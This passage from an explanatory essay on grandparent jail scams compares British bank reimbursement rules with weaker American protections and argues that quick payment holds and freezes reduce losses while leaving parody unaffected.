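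Since 7 October 2024, British banks have also generally had to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank has a reason to close accounts that scammers use, which victims can't do themselves. Banks can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The prospect of a refund seems unlikely to have much effect on a grandmother who thinks Daniel is in jail, though some critics worry that it will make people less careful.

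American victims have less protection. Blankenship warns in *The Grandparent Jail Scam* (2026) that banks won't refund a wire transfer sent to a scammer. Federal rules on electronic payments mainly cover transfers that a thief makes without permission, but in these scams victims send the money themselves.

Even the British rule would not have helped the victims described earlier. It does not cover cash, so Brightwell could not have recovered the contents of her box, and it does not cover international payments like Del Mastro's wires to Mexico. If banks make transfers harder, scammers may ask for cash more often, but cashiers can still question a large withdrawal.

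The clearest measured benefit comes from acting quickly after a payment. In 2024 the FBI stopped about two-thirds of the money in the transfers it tried to freeze. That figure covers many kinds of fraud and only money that might still be recovered, so it does not show how many grandparents a warning or a delay would protect. Banks could find out by randomly varying warnings and holds across similar payments, then counting the scams stopped and the genuine payments delayed.

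Payment controls leave parody alone because it doesn't involve asking the audience for bail money. A bank might occasionally hold a payment to a comedian who sells tickets or accepts donations, but it would not have to decide whether the act was funny or the voice was real. Payment controls would also help with the sister's riskiest prank, in which their grandmother transfers the money before the sister owns up. If the bank held the transfer overnight, the sister could confess and their grandmother could cancel it.
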